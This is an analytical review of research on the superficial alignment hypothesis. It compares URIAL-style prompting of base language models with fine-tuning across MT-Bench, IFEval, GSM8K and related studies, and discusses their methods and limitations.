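Choosing the examples worked better than piling them up. Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds the best available example at each step and never revisits earlier choices:

1. Draw 100 random examples from SkillMix.
2. Add each one separately to URIAL's three demonstrations, making 100 prompts with four demonstrations each.
3. Run every prompt on MT-Bench, with GPT-4-Turbo as a cheaper judge, and keep the example with the highest first-turn score.
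4. Discard the weaker candidates and repeat the process for a fifth and a sixth demonstration.

The resulting prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the tuned version's 8.27. Most candidates improved the score when used as a fourth demonstration, but the later steps added little.

This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the search picked its examples using the same 80 questions as the final test. With 100 candidates and noisy grades, the winner's score will be partly due to luck. Using GPT-4 for the final grades removes some of that luck, but not the luck that comes from the choice of questions.

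Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 to check for this in a similar search on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with examples from Evol-Instruct. Three added examples raised the first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 7.68 but the AlpacaEval win rate only from 8.1% to 9.2%. Ten random SkillMix examples, chosen without a search, reached a win rate of 14.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried these Evol-Instruct examples on two other base models. With one, two and three added examples, Mixtral-8x22B scored 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58, compared with 8.28 for URIAL alone. A long-context version of Llama-2-7B scored 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10, compared with 5.19 for URIAL alone. They suggest that the best demonstrations depend on how a model was pre-trained. They may be right, but most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Either way, the results give little reason to expect that examples found on one model will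 reliably help another.

### Prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples

The official tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt can hold. To compare fine-tuning and prompting more fairly, Zhao and colleagues drew the examples for both from the same dataset. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B on randomly chosen examples, from as few as 3 to as many as 4,000, and compared the results with prompting.

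With SkillMix examples, prompting and fine-tuning had similar first-turn scores on Mistral up to 50 examples, and prompting was ahead on Llama from 3 to 30. Prompting is therefore a reasonable alternative to fine-tuning when there are only a few good examples and the model has to answer single questions. Fine-tuning has the advantage with larger datasets because it can use thousands of examples, while a prompt runs out of space or stops improving.

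Prompting's lead on the smallest datasets may be partly due to the fine-tuning setup. Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate per model for all dataset sizes. With three examples, two per batch and six passes through the data, fine-tuning makes at most 12 small updates to the weights. Fine-tuning might do better with a setup chosen for tiny datasets.

The difference is much clearer in the second turn, where fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved the score and prompting with them lowered it. This may be because a fine-tuned model's prompt contains only the actual conversation, while a prompted model's also contains the unrelated example questions.

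### How far each method moves the model's predictions

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each method changes the probabilities of the next token, using a quantity called KL divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the vocabulary, it is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

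"Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following?" compares the token predictions of plain Mistral-7B-v0.2 with those of three altered versions: one with the URIAL prompt, one fine-tuned on three SkillMix examples, and one fine-tuned on all 4,000. All four models received the same 25 questions and answers from SkillMix, with each answer fed in token by token, and each altered version's prediction was compared with the plain model's at every position.

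URIAL changed the base model's predictions substantially only at the first few tokens, and its effect then quickly fell to about zero. Fine-tuning changed the predictions throughout the answer, even with three training examples, and the change was larger with 4,000. As in Lin and colleagues' token comparison, every model received the same partial answer. Once a few tokens of a good answer are in place, they already indicate what kind of text the base model is continuing, so the URIAL prompt adds little.

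When a model writes an answer by itself, a different opening can still change the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers to AIME problems with "Alright", the usual first word of the version trained with reinforcement learning. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, compared with 19.3% for the trained version. When they also used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed later on, accuracy reached 18.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing later tokens, and a prompt that affects only the opening would not produce it.

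The fine-tuning figures need some caution because the model trained on all 4,000 SkillMix examples had already seen the 25 test answers 15 times each, so its predictions on them would naturally differ from the base model's. A larger divergence from the base model also doesn't mean a better assistant. Fine-tuning on three examples changed Mistral's predictions much more than URIAL did, yet with so few examples, fine-tuning and prompting had about the same first-turn scores.

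## Does the shortfall show that alignment is more than format?

The shortfall doesn't by itself show that alignment is more than format, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their introduction calls URIAL's original results strong support for it, and they describe their own results as a "more nuanced picture" of prompting as an alignment method.

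"Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following?" explains the shortfall with a conjecture that a base model can infer the style of an answer from its prompt, but that the learning signal is too weak for the model to benefit from a large number of examples. This would fit the plateau after 10 to 30 demonstrations, though the paper does not test it directly. The paper also acknowledges that its search for better examples was small and that it covered instruction following but not safety.

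### The argument a critic could make

A critic could still turn the shortfall into an argument against the hypothesis:

1. If alignment training teaches only format, then showing a base model the right format should make it as good as the tuned model.
2. The URIAL prompt shows the format.
3. Base models with URIAL still do worse than tuned models.
4. So alignment training teaches more than format.

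The shortfall itself is well supported, but the first two steps are much weaker.

One problem is that a prompt may be a poor way to bring out an ability the model already has. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) tested URIAL in several languages. In Spanish, a Llama base model averaged 3.69 out of 5 for safety with three demonstrations and 4.85 with twelve, while the tuned version averaged 4.93. The base model's weights were the same with both prompts, so the shorter prompt had failed to bring out something the model could do. Someone who saw only the three-demonstration score might have concluded that safe behavior in Spanish required tuning.

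URIAL's examples also cover only part of the format. They include no dialogue, and adding some narrowed the second-turn gap considerably. Nor does the version that Zhao and colleagues print have an example of writing code or extracting facts from a text, two of the three categories in which Llama-3-70B fell furthest behind. The gap in the third, mathematics, is harder to explain this way, because it was just as large even though one of the examples is a worked maths problem.

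Finally, the tuned models had learned much besides format, since their training can include a lot of practice in mathematics and coding. If "alignment" covers everything a developer does to a base model, this practice counts as alignment, and the critic's conclusion may well be true. If it only means teaching a model to act as an assistant, the comparison mixes alignment with other training, and we can't separate their effects using the scores of official releases.

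Ponce and Etchegoyhen found some evidence that the gap between URIAL and a tuned model depends on how the tuned model was trained. On Lin and colleagues' test set, in English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.85 out of 5 with URIAL and 4.62 when tuned. EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, scored 4.27 with URIAL and 4.29 when tuned. Of the two tuned models, only Llama had preference training. Smaller models from the same families showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 1.50 points for Llama and 0.32 for EuroLLM. The families also differ in their pre-training and instruction data, so preference training is only one possible cause.

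### What the shortfall does refute

The results are much more damaging to the stronger claim that a short, fixed prompt can replace tuning. A clear loss by prompted models on a reasonable test is enough to refute that claim, whatever the reason for the loss.

Other researchers have found the same shortfall. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, ran MT-Bench on three sizes of Llama 2:

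| Llama 2 model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.39 | 6.54 | 2.31 | 4.88 |
| 13B | 4.71 | 6.71 | 2.78 | 5.05 |
| 70B | 6.34 | 6.65 | 4.34 | 5.98 |

Every prompted model trailed its tuned version on both turns, and the gap was wider on the second. Even Llama-2-70B trailed on the first turn, where it had narrowly beaten its tuned version in Zhao and colleagues' paper. The scores here are generally lower than in that paper, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

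Huang and colleagues also used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The 7B model averaged 20.6% with URIAL, 26.5% with no prompt and 41.5% when tuned. Because a program grades the answers, an AI judge's preference for a certain style can't explain the gap.

On some other tests, the prompted models did better than the tuned ones. The 70B model with URIAL beat its tuned version on a sample from Lin and colleagues' test set. It also led by 46.9 to 41.3 on a test of using software tools, although that test had only 100 samples and the prompted 7B model lost to its tuned version. On a set of factual questions, the 70B model was right 42.2% of the time with no prompt, 34.3% with URIAL and 29.4% when tuned. An answer counted as right only if it appeared in the first sentence, so a friendly opening could lower a model's score. Still, these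 results are roughly what one would expect if factual knowledge comes from pre-training.

One result from Huang and colleagues supports the critic. They fine-tuned the 7B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and it averaged 3.36 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the 3.35 it got with URIAL. The separate tuned version averaged 5.71. If prompting were simply a weak way of conveying format, fine-tuning on a thousand good examples should have helped more. However, they used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the gain.

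Prompting also works less well outside English and in small models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen's two mid-sized models averaged, across English, French and Spanish, 3.98 with URIAL and 4.45 when tuned. In Basque, a Llama model adapted to the language scored 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 when tuned. Llama 3.2 1B gave unusable answers 13.4% of the time with URIAL, because it either never stopped writing or produced unrequested code.

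### Can a base model write a tuned model's answers?

To argue that a base model already has the abilities of its tuned version, one would ideally get it to produce the same answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried this with 7B versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset. Their most successful method worked as follows:

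1. The tuned model answers a question, and GPT-4 summarizes the answer.
2. The base model receives three similar questions, each with a summary and the tuned model's full answer.
3. The prompt ends with the new question and the summary of the tuned model's answer to it.
4. The base model writes five answers, and the researchers keep the one closest to the tuned model's.

They measured closeness by word overlap, dividing the number of distinct word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If each answer has 100 stems and they share 50, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

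On the open-ended questions, the base Llama 2 reached a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned model's answers, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers by the tuned model to the same question. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover the behavior of tuned models from base models, and count this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

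But the summaries gave the base model much of the answer, because the tuned model had already decided what to say. A summary can also contain facts that the base model would never have produced. The experiment shows that a base model can turn given content into an assistant's answer, which is a matter of format, but it leaves open whether the base model would have found the content alone. Even without summaries, examples written by the tuned model brought the answers closer, though by less.

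The comparison also favored the base model, because it set that model's best of five attempts against the tuned model's average. Word overlap can miss a wrong number or a missing "not". Lake and colleagues removed most coding, rewriting and summarization tasks from the LIMA questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about coding, where the MT-Bench gaps were large. They also found a shortfall with the ordinary URIAL prompt. On the controversial questions, Llama 2 scored 4.00 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the tuned model scored 4.78.

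### How much of alignment fits in the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. Their definition depends on how a language model is built. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, which represents what the model has made of it. A final layer, *W*, turns *h* into a score for every possible next token:

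scores = *Wh*

Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a change to *W* alone can capture it. Such a change can make the model prefer other words, but it can't alter how the model processes the text beforehand. They froze the rest of the base model and trained the last layer to match the tuned model's next-token probabilities. They then compared the result with URIAL and the tuned model:

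| Model | Maths problems solved | True and informative answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| With URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| With a new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Tuned version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| With URIAL | 17.7% | 50% | 5% |
| With a new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Tuned version | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

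Across both sizes, the new last layer recovered 58% of the gain from tuning in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness, while URIAL recovered 27% and 41%. So even if we accept this definition, URIAL recovers only about half of the superficial part of alignment, and we can't use its shortfall to measure how much of alignment is not superficial.

Safety is different, because URIAL alone removed most of the harmful answers. A prompt seems to bring out refusals of plainly harmful requests easily. Prompting might have looked better if Zhao and colleagues had included safety.

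On one maths problem, the base model with a new last layer gave a well-formatted answer but got the arithmetic wrong. The problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastries. The original base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it worked out the cost of each kind correctly, as the tuned model did, and set out the sum 204 + 160 + 330, but it gave the total as 894 instead of 694.

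The 58% figure applies only to Llama 2. The new last layer recovered about 25% of the maths gain for a Mistral model and 38% for a small Qwen model. Chen and colleagues also took their training questions from the same four datasets as the test questions, so the new layer may have learned patterns specific to those tasks. The definition is also open to dispute, because a change of format might require changes earlier in the network, for example to keep track of who said what in a conversation, and this method would count those changes as deep knowledge.

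### More training data keeps helping

The hypothesis also implies that training on more than a small number of examples should help little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer.

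Performance (*P*) kept rising with the number of examples (*D*), roughly following a power law:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 2⁴ = 16 times as many examples. So the returns diminish, but there is no point at which the model has simply learned the format and stops improving.

Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. For mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

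They also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and one on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA version solved 14.7% and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers to these problems, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. The AI judge was rewarding style, which weakens the early evidence for the hypothesis, because that evidence relied heavily on which answers people or AI models preferred.

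Another experiment may help explain why prompting works poorly on base models. Raghavendra and colleagues put a recent news event in the prompt and asked a question that required one further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the story. The base model got 34% right, while a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions got 71%, although its training data contained none of the new events. So tuning can improve how well a model uses the information in its prompt, and a prompted base model lacks that improvement.

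These results are strong evidence that alignment isn't finished after a few examples, but weaker evidence that tuning creates new abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that a model may instead be learning to apply reasoning it could already do. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Measuring alignment in bits

Much of this dispute arises because words like "format" and "capabilities" are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a measurable quantity, the length of a computer program.

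A program written from scratch to solve grade-school maths problems with 90% accuracy would probably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and calculate the answer. If the program could use a pre-trained model without counting the model's weights towards its length, it might need only a few lines of code and a good prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

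In symbols, let *T* be the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

C(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on *T*.

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, this length is small even though a program without the model would have to be long.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. Some contained a compressed prompt, some compressed training data with code to fine-tune on it, and others extra weights. Prompts were usually best at the smallest sizes, where they brought modest gains. Training on data did better at medium sizes, and adding weights did best at the largest.

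Some very short programs worked surprisingly well. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the base model Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. No base model in the study solved more than 29.6% without help.

Olmo3-7B needed a far longer program, about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (three megabytes), to reach its best score on IFEval. For the tuned version, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (a little over a kilobyte) brought almost no further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that later training makes it much easier to reach. They note that the tuned models had trained on data for both IFEval and GSM8K, which may explain part of the difference.

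They can use this to reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. Their own version of the hypothesis doesn't predict that a few examples will bring out a model's best performance, because the length of the program depends on the target score. A short program can achieve a good score, while a better score requires much more information. For example, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and the largest programs they tried did not improve on this by much.

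The reply is fair, and it answers the critic's argument about URIAL. URIAL is a very short program, so on this account we should expect it to help a base model without matching full tuning. But the new hypothesis is much harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for alignment to count as superficial. They also drop format from the definition. Three megabytes of training data can teach a model how to solve problems as well as how to present answers, and program length doesn't distinguish between the two.

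Some of their results fit poorly with the word "superficial" under any definition. SmolLM3, a base model with three billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of the model itself. Its tuned version scored 82.8%. Shorter or better programs may exist, since the method can show that a given length is enough but not that it is necessary.
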